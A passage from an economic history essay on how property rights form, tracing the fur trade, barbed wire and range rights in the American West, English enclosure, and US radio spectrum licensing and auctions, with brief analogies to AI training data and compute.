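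Suppose the company can sell a pelt in London for 12 shillings and pays hunters goods worth 5. If it offers 8 instead, they will bring in more pelts this year, but it will earn less on each and leave fewer beaver to breed. A sole buyer can keep its price at 5 and buy the offspring's pelts later. But if a French trader nearby offers 7, hunters will sell him the pelts the company hoped to buy later. Keeping its price low no longer conserves the beaver, so the company raises its price too.

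Because the single buyer expected to profit from next year's animals, it did part of an owner's job without needing to patrol the forest or identify trespassers. Hill reports that the company actively discouraged over-trapping where it had a monopoly. But low prices may have mattered more than any skill in managing wildlife. According to Feit (2007), when the company tried to restock beaver in the mid-nineteenth century, its leaders at first misunderstood how to conserve them.

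This form of conservation came at the hunters' expense, because when European prices rose, the company paid them little more at Fort Churchill and kept most of the gain. It also depended on the company remaining the only buyer and caring about later years. A monopolist in urgent need of money might have bought everything at once.

In 1821 the company merged with its main rival and regained its monopoly over a much larger area. Its governor, George Simpson, wrote in 1828 that the company was trying to confine families to separate hunting grounds, and that he found their habits very difficult to change. Even as the sole buyer, the company evidently saw some advantage in clearer rights. But Simpson's policy cannot have created the territories in eastern James Bay, because Morantz found that traders had described them in 1814.

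### What remains of Demsetz's claim

The fur trade supports a weaker claim than the one Demsetz made. As furs became more valuable, people had more reason to mark and defend hunting grounds, and the territories around Quebec seem to have become firmer as the trade grew. Around Fort Albany and York Factory, the higher value also gave hunters more reason to kill beaver quickly, and if rights strengthened at all, they did so too slowly to keep up with the killing. By the same reasoning, a rise in the value of training data or chips makes people more likely to seek exclusive rights, but it is weak evidence that they will get them.

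Excluding outsiders could also become harder after a right had formed. In eastern James Bay, traders in the 1820s described hunters who guarded their land jealously, and one in 1842 reported that they rested parts of it for two or three years so that the animals could recover. The system relied on neighbours respecting it. Railways and aircraft later brought in outside trappers who did not, and some of them used poison or dynamited beaver lodges. Many Cree believed that the government denied their rights altogether. In 1927, hunters at Grand Lac Victoria, to the south, slaughtered animals whenever they heard that strangers were in the area, because anything they spared would go to someone else.

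Quebec began to set up beaver preserves in 1932, usually with a ban on trapping for several seasons and then a quota for each district. From 1938, the Cree, the company and the federal and provincial governments created registered traplines, which gave each family group a defined area under a head man. Officials believed they were copying the old hunting grounds.

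## Enclosing grazing land in England and the American West

In the late 1870s, barbed wire gave farmers and ranchers on the American Great Plains a cheap way to guard a boundary, which trappers in the forest had lacked. By 1885 it cost at most a third as much as wooden fencing. The American West is therefore a good test of whether people secure firmer property rights when keeping others out becomes cheaper. England's enclosures show more clearly who gains. From about 1750, Parliament let the larger landowners in a village divide its shared fields and pastures over their neighbours' objections. Historians still disagree about whether this produced more food or only raised rents.

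### Range rights before barbed wire

In the 1870s and 1880s, ranchers drove cattle onto dry western grassland that the federal government owned and offered mainly to farmers. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim up to 160 acres by living on the land and improving it for five years. *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier* (Libecap 2006) estimates that one cow needed at least 25 acres, so a homestead could feed about six. A viable ranch commonly needed 10,000 acres or more.

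Ranchers divided the range by custom. The first rancher to develop a water supply and stock the land around it could keep using that land without interference from the others. Cattle from neighbouring ranches still mixed, so the ranchers who shared a range formed an association and held the grass as common property.

*De Facto and De Jure Property Rights* (Alston, Harris and Mueller, 2009) describes how the ranchers' associations kept other ranchers out without a fence, by controlling who could join the roundup. Twice a year the members gathered all the cattle together, in spring to brand the calves and in autumn to pick out animals for market. A rancher working alone would have needed far more labour per animal. An association could close its range by announcing in a newspaper that the range was full and refusing newcomers a place in the roundup, as a group in Montana did in 1883.

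The associations also had to keep members from exploiting one another. The Little Missouri River association required at least seven bulls for every hundred cows, because a rancher could otherwise save money by relying on his neighbours' bulls. Range rights became valuable enough to sell because the range was no longer open to all. In one ranch sale in 1884, at the peak of the cattle boom, they were worth about $200,000, not counting the animals or the land the ranch owned.

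The associations were less successful at limiting their own herds. In the severe winter of 1886–87, cattle losses in Montana ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, depending mostly on how overstocked the range was. The roundup also gave the associations no power over farmers, who had little need for it.

### What barbed wire changed

Farmers on the plains had legal title to their land but could not keep cattle off their crops. Wood was scarce, hedges were costly to control, and animals broke through smooth iron wire. Joseph Glidden, an Illinois farmer, patented the first practical barbed wire in 1874. With cheap steel, the price of a hundred pounds of wire fell from $20 in 1874 to $1.80 in 1897.

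*Barbed Wire* (Hornbeck 2010) gives fence prices by the rod, which is 16.5 feet. A square mile has a four-mile boundary, or 1,280 rods. A 160-acre homestead, half a mile on each side, has a boundary of 640 rods.

| Fence | Price per rod | Square mile (640 acres) | Homestead (160 acres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, 1871 | $0.91–1.31 | $1,165–1,677 | $582–838 |
| Barbed wire, 1874 | $0.60 | $768 | $384 |
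| Barbed wire, 1885 | under $0.30 | under $384 | under $192 |

At the government's usual price of $1.25 an acre, the homestead was worth $200. A wooden fence around it cost roughly three to four times that, but by 1885 a wire fence cost less than the land. These fence prices are from Iowa, and wood cost more where there were no trees. Fencing the homestead cost twice as much per acre as fencing the square mile, because the homestead had a quarter of the area but half the boundary.

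Anderson and Hill's marginal analysis predicts that people will buy more protection when its price falls. This happened in the Dakotas, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas, where the total length of wire fencing grew from 12 million rods in 1880 to 413 million in 1900.

Farms on the plains might have improved in those years anyway, as railways spread and settlers moved west. To separate out the effect of barbed wire, Hornbeck relied on the fact that it mattered most where wood was scarcest. A farmer with five or ten acres of woodland nearby could already cut enough rails for a fence. Hornbeck used census figures for 377 counties in six states to estimate how counties with no woodland changed compared with counties that were 6 per cent woodland. Barbed wire was still rare in 1880, but by 1900 farmers used it for almost all new fences. If barbed wire was responsible for the improvement, the counties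 without woodland should have caught up only between those dates.

That is largely what happened. From 1880 to 1900, the share of farmland that farmers had improved, for example by ploughing it, rose by 19 percentage points more in counties without woodland. The changes did not differ significantly in the decade before or the two decades after. In the 1880s, land values in the treeless counties rose relative to the others by about half their 1880 level. Hornbeck puts the total gain at $103 million, or 0.9 per cent of national income.

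The most persuasive evidence is crop yields, which rose by 23 per cent more in the treeless counties during the 1880s. The gain was 29 per cent for corn, wheat and other grains, which cattle ruin by trampling. There was no gain for hay, which cattle damage less. Better weather or a new railway would probably have helped hay as well.

The estimate for settlement is weaker. The share of county land in farms rose by 26 percentage points more where there was no woodland, but this falls to about 15 when Hornbeck controls for how far west a county lay and its distance from St Louis. Barbed wire also helped farmers manage their own animals, as well as keep out other people's. If managing their own animals had been its main use, more farms should have combined cattle with crops, but counties specialised in one or the other.

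Hornbeck's results support the part of Demsetz's theory about the cost of exclusion better than any evidence from the fur trade does, because the price of steel fell for reasons unrelated to farming on the plains. They also show that a title may be worth little to an owner who cannot enforce it, since the farmers' legal ownership stayed the same throughout.

### Who has to pay for the fence

English common law made the owner of a stray cow pay for the crops it ate. The American colonies reversed this to encourage livestock raising. Under a fence-out rule, a farmer could claim damages only if he had enclosed his land with a fence that met the legal standard. In Kansas in 1859, a post-and-rail fence had to be at least four and a half feet high. Under a fence-in rule, also called a herd law, the livestock owner was liable whether or not the farmer had a fence. Some laws fell in between, such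 as Iowa's 1868 law, which made owners liable for damage their animals did at night.

Geometry helps explain why the law changed as farmers arrived. A square ranch of 10,000 acres has nearly 16 miles of boundary, and a homestead has two. If the farms near a ranch do not share fences, fencing them is cheaper than fencing the ranch until there are about eight. *Fence Laws* (Huang, 2023) traces the rules county by county from 1850 to 1930. Most counties on the plains had a fence-out rule before 1860, and more than half had a fence-in rule by the end of the century. When Kansas let its counties choose in the 1870s, 39 per cent switched to fence-in immediately, and 58 per cent had it by 1885.

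Coase used this case in 1960 to argue that if bargaining cost nothing, a farmer and a rancher would settle on the same use of the land whichever of them was liable, and the rule would decide only who paid. For instance, a rancher who valued the grass more than the farmer valued the crops could pay the farmer not to plant. On the plains, however, a farmer might have had to bargain with the owner of every herd within a day's walk.

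Huang tested whether the rule mattered by comparing neighbouring counties that had the same law until one of them changed it. In counties that moved liability towards ranchers, wheat's share of farmland rose by 2.3 percentage points from an average of 11 per cent, and the value of farm output per acre rose by 6 per cent. In counties that moved liability towards farmers, the share of land in farms fell by 9 percentage points from an average of 54 per cent, and population density fell by 7 per cent. Land values did not change significantly in either case.

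These estimates are provisional. The abstract of an undated version of Huang's *Fence Laws* attributes the extra output to more land under cultivation and reports no effect on average productivity. Huang shows that the neighbouring counties had similar soil and climate, but a county may have changed its law because farmers were already moving in, so the change may not have caused all of the extra output.

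Hornbeck found that herd laws did little by themselves. Nebraska made livestock owners liable for crop damage in 1871. Over the following decade, the improved share of farmland in its treeless counties fell by 22 percentage points relative to counties with some woodland, then rose by 29 points in the 1880s, after barbed wire arrived. A farmer with a right to damages still had to find out whose cow had eaten the corn, prove the loss and collect the money. The rule probably affected what people grew, as Huang finds, but on a thinly governed frontier a legal claim protected crops much less well than a fence. The same choice arises with web crawlers, where the law can either leave it to websites to put up technical barriers or make the crawler's operator responsible for staying out.

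### Fencing the public domain

Barbed wire also let people enclose land they had no right to. According to Libecap, ranchers fenced between 9 and 11 million acres of the western range, much of which belonged to the government. Homesteaders were legally entitled to settle on public land, but in Wyoming and Montana the ranchers controlled the local courts and legislatures, and a homesteader who complained risked being accused of cattle theft.

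In 1885 President Grover Cleveland ordered the illegal fences removed, and Congress passed a law against them. William Sparks, who ran the General Land Office, published the names of ranchers with illegal fences and asked the War Department to pull down the fences in Wyoming, but it did nothing. In 1887 the Secretary of the Interior forced Sparks out. Alston and colleagues date serious enforcement to 1901, when President Theodore Roosevelt sent in the cavalry.

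After the government ended the illegal fencing, the range moved closer to open access. Most of this land was too dry for farming, and the law still offered no way to claim enough of it for a ranch. Without fences, ranchers protected their ranges by having their cattle eat them bare, so that nobody else would want to bring a herd. Libecap reports that this left them with fewer calves, lighter cattle and more cattle deaths in dry years.

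The explorer and geologist John Wesley Powell had proposed a better rule in 1878, which would have allowed pasture homesteads of 2,560 acres. Congress thought these would benefit land monopolists. Ranchers weren't interested either, because they were already using the land for free. They changed their minds in the mid-1880s, when newcomers crowded the range, and asked Congress to let them lease it. By 1903, 77 per cent of ranchers in a government survey wanted some public control of grazing, according to Broadstreet's *A Short Political-Economic History of Property Rights in the American West*. More than ten bills failed before Congress acted.

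The Taylor Grazing Act of 1934 finally closed the range. It kept the land in public ownership and divided much of it into grazing districts. Libecap puts the area at about 80 million acres and Broadstreet at 142 million. The Act gave existing ranchers permits to graze in the districts for up to ten years, for a fee of five cents a head, but no title to the land. Each rancher's share depended on his past use, which he reported himself.

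The permits seem to have worked about as well as ownership. Bühler (2023), in *On the Other Side of the Fence*, used satellite images to compare vegetation on either side of the districts' boundaries. Land was at least 10 per cent more productive where ranchers had secure access, a gain similar to that from full privatisation. The gains were larger where the government had been stronger before the reform, which suggests that enforcement mattered. Bühler argues that a rancher who expects to come back next year has a reason to leave some grass, even if someone else owns the land.

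Libecap is more critical of public ownership. He points out that the permits became less secure as mining companies, conservationists and others competed for influence over the land, and that ranchers' investment suffered. The two findings are compatible, since Bühler's argument also depends on secure access, and a limited right can be enough to support investment if its holder can count on keeping it.

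About sixty years passed between the first large herds and the Taylor Grazing Act. Ranchers created informal rights within a few years and bought wire as soon as it was cheap, so private exclusion followed costs and benefits fairly closely. Legislation depended on politics and came only after overgrazing had done great damage. The Act favoured people who were already using the land, so the ranchers whose herds had been there first gained when farm values in the districts rose by more than 40 per cent in the following years.

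### How Parliament enclosed a village

According to the Hoover Institution, more than a third of English parishes still had open fields in 1750. A farmer there owned narrow strips scattered across two or three large fields. After the harvest, villagers could graze their animals on all of these fields. They also had rights over the common land, such as pasturing a cow, cutting turf for fuel or digging clay.

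Enclosure replaced scattered strips and shared grazing with compact private farms. Originally, enclosing a whole parish required every landowner to agree, so a single smallholder could block it. Neighbours could still swap strips and fence them, and many did. Parishes with few landowners reached agreement more easily and tended to enclose earlier, which is consistent with transaction costs being the obstacle.

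An Act of Parliament let landowners enclose land without every owner's consent. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes the procedure. The landowners who wanted enclosure hired a lawyer to draft a bill and posted a notice on the church door on three summer Sundays. They then sent Parliament a list of all the owners, with the value of each one's land and whether each consented. Parliament generally expected the support of owners holding three quarters or four fifths of the land by value, though it set no official figure until 1836. A committee of members checked the bill against the rules of procedure, and Parliament voted. If the bill passed, commissioners, usually three, heard everyone's claims, abolished the common rights and allotted each owner a block of land.

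Consent was counted by the value of each owner's land, so a family with 80 per cent of the land could enclose a parish against the wishes of forty smallholders who owned the rest. The smallholders then had to pay their share of the surveys, legal work, roads and fences, which cost at least £12 an acre on average. The owner of 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Those who could not borrow might have to sell. People who had habitually used the common but could not prove a right to it might receive nothing.

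Most historians now think the commissioners who carried out parliamentary enclosure were honest and followed the law carefully, which answers Karl Marx's charge that it was robbery. The complaint that enclosure was unfair remains, because the law itself let large owners decide whether to enclose and recognised some customary rights more readily than others. After the enclosure of Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63 per cent of the parish.

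### More output, or only higher rents?

Rents rose after enclosure, and for a long time writers took this as proof that the land had become more productive. The economic historian Robert Allen disputed this in 1982, after comparing 231 open and enclosed farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had visited between 1768 and 1770. He found no significant difference in productivity. If rents rose while productivity did not, the landlords' extra income must have come from someone else.

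A rise in rent after enclosure does not show whether the land produced more. Suppose a farm produces 100, of which 30 goes to the landlord and 70 to the tenant and his workers, and enclosure raises the rent by a quarter, to 37.5. If output has risen to 107.5, the tenant and workers still have 70 and nobody is worse off. If output is still 100, they have only 62.5, and the landlord has gained exactly what they lost. Because the rent is the same in both cases, one has to measure the crops to tell them apart.

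Heldring and colleagues compared wheat yields from around 1830 in parishes that had enclosed by act of Parliament and parishes that had not. A simple comparison could mislead because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Many parishes without an act had already enclosed much of their land privately and had less to gain. The economists therefore used differences between parliamentary committees, which affected a parish's chance of getting an act but not the farms themselves. Local members usually sat on these committees, and some committees passed more bills than others. For each parish, the economists calculated how often bills from nearby parishes with similar representation had succeeded, and used this to predict whether the parish would enclose by act.

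Estimated this way, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent. The figure applies to parishes where Parliament's attitude decided whether they were enclosed, and these probably had the most to gain. The estimated effect for an average parish is 75 to 78 per cent smaller, or about 10 per cent. The method could still overstate the effect if successful bills nearby helped a parish in some other way, such as by bringing better roads to the district. Leaving out the closest parishes did not change the results, which makes this less likely.

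A separate set of records shows that rents on charity-owned land rose by about 25 per cent after enclosure. If rent made up 30 per cent of income, as is usually assumed, this implies a productivity gain of 7.5 per cent. The economists prefer their estimate from yields, which also captures changes in how people farmed.

Allen's evidence is older and more limited. It predates most of the parliamentary enclosures, and nobody knows how Young chose the farms, except that he met some of the farmers at the York races. In later work, Allen himself found wheat yields 1.9 per cent higher in enclosed parishes. Enclosure probably raised output by a modest amount in a typical parish and by much more in some. Private ownership does not explain the whole increase, because enclosure also merged scattered strips, brought new roads, and let farmers plant turnips or change their crop rotations without their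 neighbours' agreement.

The two sides disagree less about distribution. Heldring and his co-authors find that enclosure raised the Gini coefficient for the value of landholdings by 0.22, on a scale from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. That is a very large increase given an average of 0.74 across their parishes, though like the 45 per cent figure, it may overstate the effect in a typical parish. More people also moved away from enclosed parishes.

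Allen was therefore probably wrong that enclosure did little for output, but right that landlords could gain at other people's expense. The landowners who petitioned Parliament had to consider only whether their own rents would cover the cost. The rule that let them overrule smallholders removed a real obstacle to better farming, but it also let them impose losses on others. A collective licence for training data could have a similar effect if the owners of the most valuable archives could accept terms on behalf of every writer. Developers would avoid millions of separate negotiations, but unless small rights holders had some protection, the large ones would probably set terms that suited themselves.

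## Radio spectrum, from free licences to auctions

The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that carry broadcasts, phone calls and Wi-Fi. Two nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so a frequency is rival. As with computing time, nobody can save an unused hour for later. Since 1927 the US government has kept ownership of the airwaves, as it did of the western grazing districts, and licensed private users. For more than fifty years officials chose among applicants at hearings and charged them nothing. They then tried lotteries, and since 1994 they have sold most new licences at auction. Economists had been recommending auctions since the 1950s, and the delay is some of the best evidence on how politics shapes property rights.

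### Interference and the Oak Leaves ruling

Regular commercial broadcasting began in the United States in November 1920, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 stations. An act of 1912, written for radio telegraphy, required each station to get a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) reports that the Commerce Department at first put all broadcasters on one frequency, then opened about 70 channels in 1923. When these filled up, the secretary, Herbert Hoover, stopped issuing licences, although a court had ruled that he could not refuse them. Anyone who wanted a channel then had to buy a station. The Chicago Tribune paid $50,000 for one in 1924. Two years later AT&T sold the New York station WEAF for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for its frequency.

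This informal market depended on Hoover's power to keep others off a channel. He lost that power in April 1926, when a federal court held that he could not punish the Zenith company for using a frequency he had not assigned to it. Broadcasters were now free to ignore the frequencies, power limits and hours in their licences, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*. A magazine reported in December that about 75 new stations had come on the air since July, that as many had changed wavelength, and that listeners were hearing squeals and whistles.

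That autumn a Chicago court found a way to deal with the problem. The Tribune's station, WGN, broadcast at 990 kilocycles (now called kilohertz), and the newspaper printed its programmes every day. When another local station moved to a nearby frequency, the Tribune sued. The defendant argued that a gap of 40 kilocycles was enough and blamed listeners' poor receivers for any interference. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, Judge Francis Wilson compared WGN's frequency to a trade name, which becomes a firm's property as customers come to know it. Because WGN had spent time and money building an audience there, Wilson held that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". He ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away.

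This was a first-possession rule, like the ranchers' range rights, but with a court to enforce it. The trade magazine Radio Broadcast welcomed the ruling as a precedent but noted that the court's jurisdiction was limited. Federal regulators adopted the same 50-kilocycle spacing for local stations the next year, which suggests the judge had understood the engineering. Nobody knows whether other courts would have followed him, because Congress intervened within weeks.

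### Licences without ownership

In December 1926, Congress passed a resolution that limited broadcasting licences to 90 days and required each applicant to waive any claim to a wavelength against the United States. Two months later, the *United States Radio Act of 1927* made the waiver permanent. The Act provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", and broadcasting licences could last up to three years. A new Federal Radio Commission would grant licences where this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and holders needed its written consent to transfer them.

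A licensed station could therefore use its channel, keep the income and call on the government to stop interference, but the government could refuse to renew the licence or block a sale. In practice the commission mostly let established stations keep what they had. Hazlett reports that it sent stations back to their old channels, declined to renew 83 licences in July 1927, and let some large broadcasters transmit at much higher power. It also refused to widen the broadcasting band, although engineers knew many more frequencies were usable. Educational stations, which mostly got part-time assignments, fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over in 1934 under an almost identical law.

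### Coase's proposal and the dispute over 1927

In 1943 the Supreme Court justified this system by pointing out that there was not enough spectrum for everyone. Coase replied in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that almost everything people use is scarce. If one person planted wheat on a piece of land while another parked cars on it, the result would be chaos too, and the usual solution is to give somebody an exclusive right to the land. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) distinguishes two questions that the Court had treated as one. One is what a right to a frequency includes, which somebody must settle to prevent interference. The other is who gets the right, and Coase proposed selling it to the highest bidder.

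Coase also wanted holders to be able to rearrange their rights by contract. Two Washington stations, WRC and WCAP, had done this in the 1920s, sharing one wavelength and agreeing their own hours until WRC bought WCAP's time. The FCC's licences prevented many such deals because they fixed the use as well as the frequency. A phone company might have offered a television station more for its channel than the station could earn from it, but the company could not have used the licence to carry calls.

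Leo Herzel, then a law student, had proposed auctions in 1951, after reading a book on how a socialist state might use prices. When Coase presented his version to the FCC in 1959, one commissioner asked, "Is this all a big joke?", according to *The Anticommons in HD* (Hazlett, 2012).

Hazlett's 1990 article showed that Congress had seriously considered prices before rejecting them, contrary to what Coase believed. Senators in 1926 had discussed the trade in stations at length, and one of them was shocked that channels were going to whoever could pay. The legislators who wrote the Radio Act knew that courts were starting to recognise rights based on prior use, and wanted to stop this. In Hazlett's account, the Act was a bargain in which large broadcasters got free channels and protection from new competitors, and politicians got influence over a powerful medium.

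Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Congress knew what it was rejecting but doubt that its motives were mainly selfish. They find that lawmakers repeatedly said they feared a few companies would control the airwaves and, through them, public opinion. Rivals could always start another newspaper, but the number of radio channels seemed fixed.

If preventing concentration was the aim, the Act did poorly at first. By the end of 1938, stations belonging to national networks used 97 per cent of the country's night-time broadcasting power. Hazlett (2014) treats the decision to re-enact the law in 1934 as key evidence of what Congress intended, because Congress had by then seen seven years of results. But the power to withhold licences did eventually serve the purpose Moss and Fein describe. In 1941 the FCC used it to loosen the networks' hold over local stations, and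 the Supreme Court upheld the new rules. This would have been harder if the government had recognised WGN's claim as full ownership. Both motives probably played a part, but the record of who benefited is stronger evidence for Hazlett's account than the speeches are for Moss and Fein's.

### Hearings and lotteries

When several applicants wanted the same licence, the FCC held a comparative hearing, at which each tried to show that it would serve the public best. The winner paid nothing for the licence and could later sell the station, with the FCC's approval, for whatever the channel was worth. One estimate put the annual value of the channels used by 492 television stations in 1975 at $847 million in 1985 prices, or about $1.7 million each. Applicants therefore had good reason to spend heavily on lawyers and political contacts, and licensees to avoid annoying the people who would decide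 on renewal.

Mobile phones made hearings impractical. The FCC had to award two licences in each of 734 local markets. It held hearings for the first 30 markets, then switched to lotteries, which Congress had authorised in 1981. Between 1984 and 1989 it gave away 1,408 licences by lottery. Entrants had to show that they could build and run a phone network, so firms called application mills sold them the paperwork. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, about 280 for each licence.

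A lottery removes favouritism but, as in a race to claim land, entrants can together spend as much as the prize is worth. If a licence is worth $1 million and an application costs $2,000, up to 500 people may find it worthwhile to enter, spending $1 million in total. The actual waste was less than the licences were worth. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) puts the wasted spending at between $500 million and $1 billion, and the revenue the Treasury gave up at several times that. The limit of one entry per person in each market probably limited the waste. Many winners made large profits by reselling their licences to companies that wanted to run a network.

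### How the ascending auction works

Congress authorised auctions in 1993. The FCC adopted the simultaneous ascending auction, designed by the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. It offers many licences at once. After each round of bidding, the FCC announces the highest bid on every licence, and in the next round bidders may top it by at least a set amount. Bidding stays open on all the licences until a round passes with no new bid on any of them. A firm that stops bidding loses its right to bid later, which prevents firms from waiting to see what the others do.

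Suppose the FCC offers two licences, East and West, and bids rise by 1 at a time. Ash values East at 10 and West at 8. Birch values East at 9 and West at 5. Each needs only one licence. A third firm, Cedar, wants only West and values it at 4. In each round, a firm that holds no high bid bids on the licence that would give it the larger profit.

| Round | What happens | High bid on East | High bid on West |
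|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash and Birch tie on East, and a random draw favours Ash; Cedar bids on West | Ash, 1 | Cedar, 1 |
| 2–4 | Birch and Ash outbid each other | Birch, 4 | Cedar, 1 |
| 5 | Ash switches to West | Birch, 4 | Ash, 2 |
| 6 | Cedar raises its bid | Birch, 4 | Cedar, 3 |
| 7 | Ash returns to East | Ash, 5 | Cedar, 3 |
| 8 | Birch raises its bid | Birch, 6 | Cedar, 3 |
| 9 | Ash switches to West again | Birch, 6 | Ash, 4 |
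| 10 | Nobody bids, and the auction ends | Birch, 6 | Ash, 4 |

In round 5, for example, Ash would pay 5 for East and make a profit of 5, or pay 2 for West and make 6. The final allocation is worth 17 to the winners, the most possible. If the FCC had sold East first, Ash would have had to guess the price of West. It might have bought East for about 9, leaving West to Birch, for a total value of 15.

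The design works less well when licences are worth more together than apart. A firm that values a pair at 12, but either licence alone at 2, might bid 5 for each, lose one and have to pay 5 for the other.

### Revenue, defaults and buying rights back

The first auction, of ten national paging licences, opened on 25 July 1994 and raised $617 million in 47 rounds over five days. The following March, 99 mobile phone licences sold for $7 billion. By the end of 2008 the FCC had sold 27,484 licences in 73 auctions for $52.6 billion, and a single auction that ended in 2021 raised about $81 billion.

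Revenue is a poor measure of the benefit to society because it is a transfer from bidders to the Treasury. Hazlett and colleagues estimate by rule of thumb that auctions avoided about $17 billion of waste, a third of the revenue up to 2008. They also point out that regulators still decide how much spectrum to release and, largely, what it is used for. A government that wants high bids may have a reason to keep spectrum scarce.

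Auctions can also fail if winners do not have to pay promptly. In 1996 the FCC reserved a set of licences called the C block for small businesses and let them pay in instalments. They bid more than $9 billion in total, roughly two and a half times as much per megahertz as larger companies had paid a year earlier, and several winners then went bankrupt.

Easy credit encourages high bids because a buyer can default if the licence proves worthless. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing. A buyer who must pay in full will bid at most 10. A buyer who pays a tenth of the bid now, and the rest only if the licence proves valuable, can bid up to about 18 before expecting to lose money. The bidders most willing to default may therefore win, rather than those who would make the best use of the licence.

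The largest C-block winner, NextWave, had bid about $4.7 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in 1998, and the FCC tried to take back its licences and sell them again. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law protected NextWave from losing the licences for failure to pay, even though communications law still said that nobody could own a channel.

By then many of the frequencies that phone companies wanted belonged, in practice, to television stations. In 2012 Congress authorised the FCC to buy the stations out, and the FCC did so in the incentive auction of 2016 and 2017. It offered each station a high price to give up its channel, then lowered the offer round by round, and stations dropped out when it became too low for them. Phone companies then bid for the frequencies that this would free. If their bids did not cover the cost, the FCC ran both halves of the auction again for less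 spectrum.

In the first attempt, stations wanted $86 billion for 126 megahertz, and phone companies offered about $23 billion. The fourth attempt succeeded. Phone companies paid $19.8 billion, 175 stations received about $10 billion, and the FCC moved many of the remaining stations to other channels to free a continuous block of 84 megahertz. The purchase moved spectrum to a more valuable use without forcing anyone to sell. Free licences had a long-term cost, however, because the public had to buy back rights it had originally given away. Some sellers had paid full price for their stations, so the windfall had often gone to an earlier owner.

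### Bands that anyone may use

Some of the most heavily used frequencies have no licensees. In 1985 the FCC opened several bands to anyone whose equipment met certain technical rules, and Wi-Fi and Bluetooth later came to use them. A Wi-Fi router must transmit at low power and tolerate interference from other devices. Its owner has no right to exclude neighbours from the band and no claim against them if their signals interfere.

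This is open access with a limit on how much each user can interfere with the others. A weak signal fades within a house or two, so most users never come into conflict, and negotiating with everyone who walked past with a phone would be far more trouble than the occasional slow connection. By Demsetz's reasoning, exclusion would bring too little gain to be worthwhile. It is easier to justify for a television transmitter that covers a whole city. ITIF's *Coase and WiFi* (2015) argues that Coase's reasoning supports unlicensed as well as licensed bands, because his main target was detailed government control of who could do what.

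It is hard to decide how much spectrum to leave open. A phone company can bid for a band, but millions of Wi-Fi users cannot easily combine to bid against it, so regulators have to judge which use is worth more without a market price to guide them. *Spectrum supercycle* (Blackman, 2026) reports that Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has been trying to balance mobile networks and Wi-Fi in the upper part of the 6 gigahertz band.

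### Why auctions came 35 years after Coase

People proposed charging for spectrum long before auctions began, so ignorance of the idea cannot explain the delay. Hazlett's 1998 article lists dozens of such proposals that failed. The House of Representatives passed a bill for licence fees in 1932. A congressman proposed auctioning television licences in 1958, a year before Coase's article. The FCC charged fees in the early 1970s until the courts made it refund them, and from 1981 officials asked for auctions almost every year.

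Hazlett's explanation begins with the US Constitution, which severely limits the government's power to tell broadcasters what to say. A station with a valuable free licence has something to lose, so it may carry the programmes politicians want without being explicitly ordered to. An earlier draft, *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1995), compares the licence's value to a bond that a badly behaved holder would forfeit. An auction would have sent that value to the Treasury. By the 1990s, however, phone services had become a much larger part of the FCC's work, and politicians had little interest in influencing phone calls.

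The details of the 1993 law fit this account well. Congress allowed auctions for phone and data services but excluded broadcast radio and television, and it exempted existing licence holders from bidding for renewal. The lotteries fit less well, because they stopped officials from choosing the winners, just as auctions would have. Hazlett adds that officials, like the managers of state enterprises under socialism, can gain from underpricing what they hand out, while taxpayers bear the cost.

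Wyman (2005), in *From Fur to Fish*, argues that accounts based on Demsetz neglect the state, although private property often emerges through a political process. Wyman studies ocean fishing. The United States took control of fisheries up to 200 miles from its coast in 1976 but was slow to introduce tradable shares of the catch, even though open access was causing familiar problems.

Libecap explains how disputes over sharing the gains can stall a reform that would benefit society. Suppose the holders of a band get 80 from it and everyone else gets 20. A reform would raise the total from 100 to 140, but leave the holders with 50 and everyone else with 90. The holders will oppose it unless they are paid at least 30. The others could pay up to 70 without ending up worse off, so a deal is possible, but the two sides must agree on a figure, and the holders can gain by exaggerating their losses.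 Libecap finds that such agreements tend to come late, after much of the resource's value has been lost, and that the payments needed to win support change the right itself. He also argues that auctions work best when nobody yet has a claim, which is a reason to sell any future compute permits from the start.

The law professor Saul Levmore, in *Two Stories about the Evolution of Property Rights* (2002), pointed out that the same change can often be explained in two ways. In one, a new right appears because it reduces waste. In the other, an organised group gets the right because it can outmanoeuvre people who are harder to organise. The fact that a right appeared doesn't show which explanation is true, but the details of the right may help. The need to prevent interference explains why the 1927 commission gave stations exclusive channels, but not why it refused to open more channels to ease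 the crowding. More channels would also have brought the established stations new competitors.

Defenders of the efficiency account reply that waste limits which policies can survive politically. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1983 that a policy becomes harder to defend as it destroys more value. If a policy takes $5 from one group to give $4 to another, the losers have only slightly more reason to fight than the winners, but if it takes $20 to give the same $4, they have five times as much. Free licences became more wasteful as demand for mobile phones grew. New Zealand began auctioning spectrum in 1989, and dozens of countries now do the same.

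Recent events in Washington partly support both sides. The FCC's authority to hold auctions expired on 9 March 2023. Seven bills and a Senate amendment to extend or restore it failed over two Congresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority*. In July 2025 Congress restored it until September 2034 as part of a budget law. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) notes that the FCC must auction at least 800 megahertz but may not auction two ranges of frequencies that the military uses heavily. The expected proceeds, more than $85 billion by 2034 according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), gave Congress a strong reason to act.

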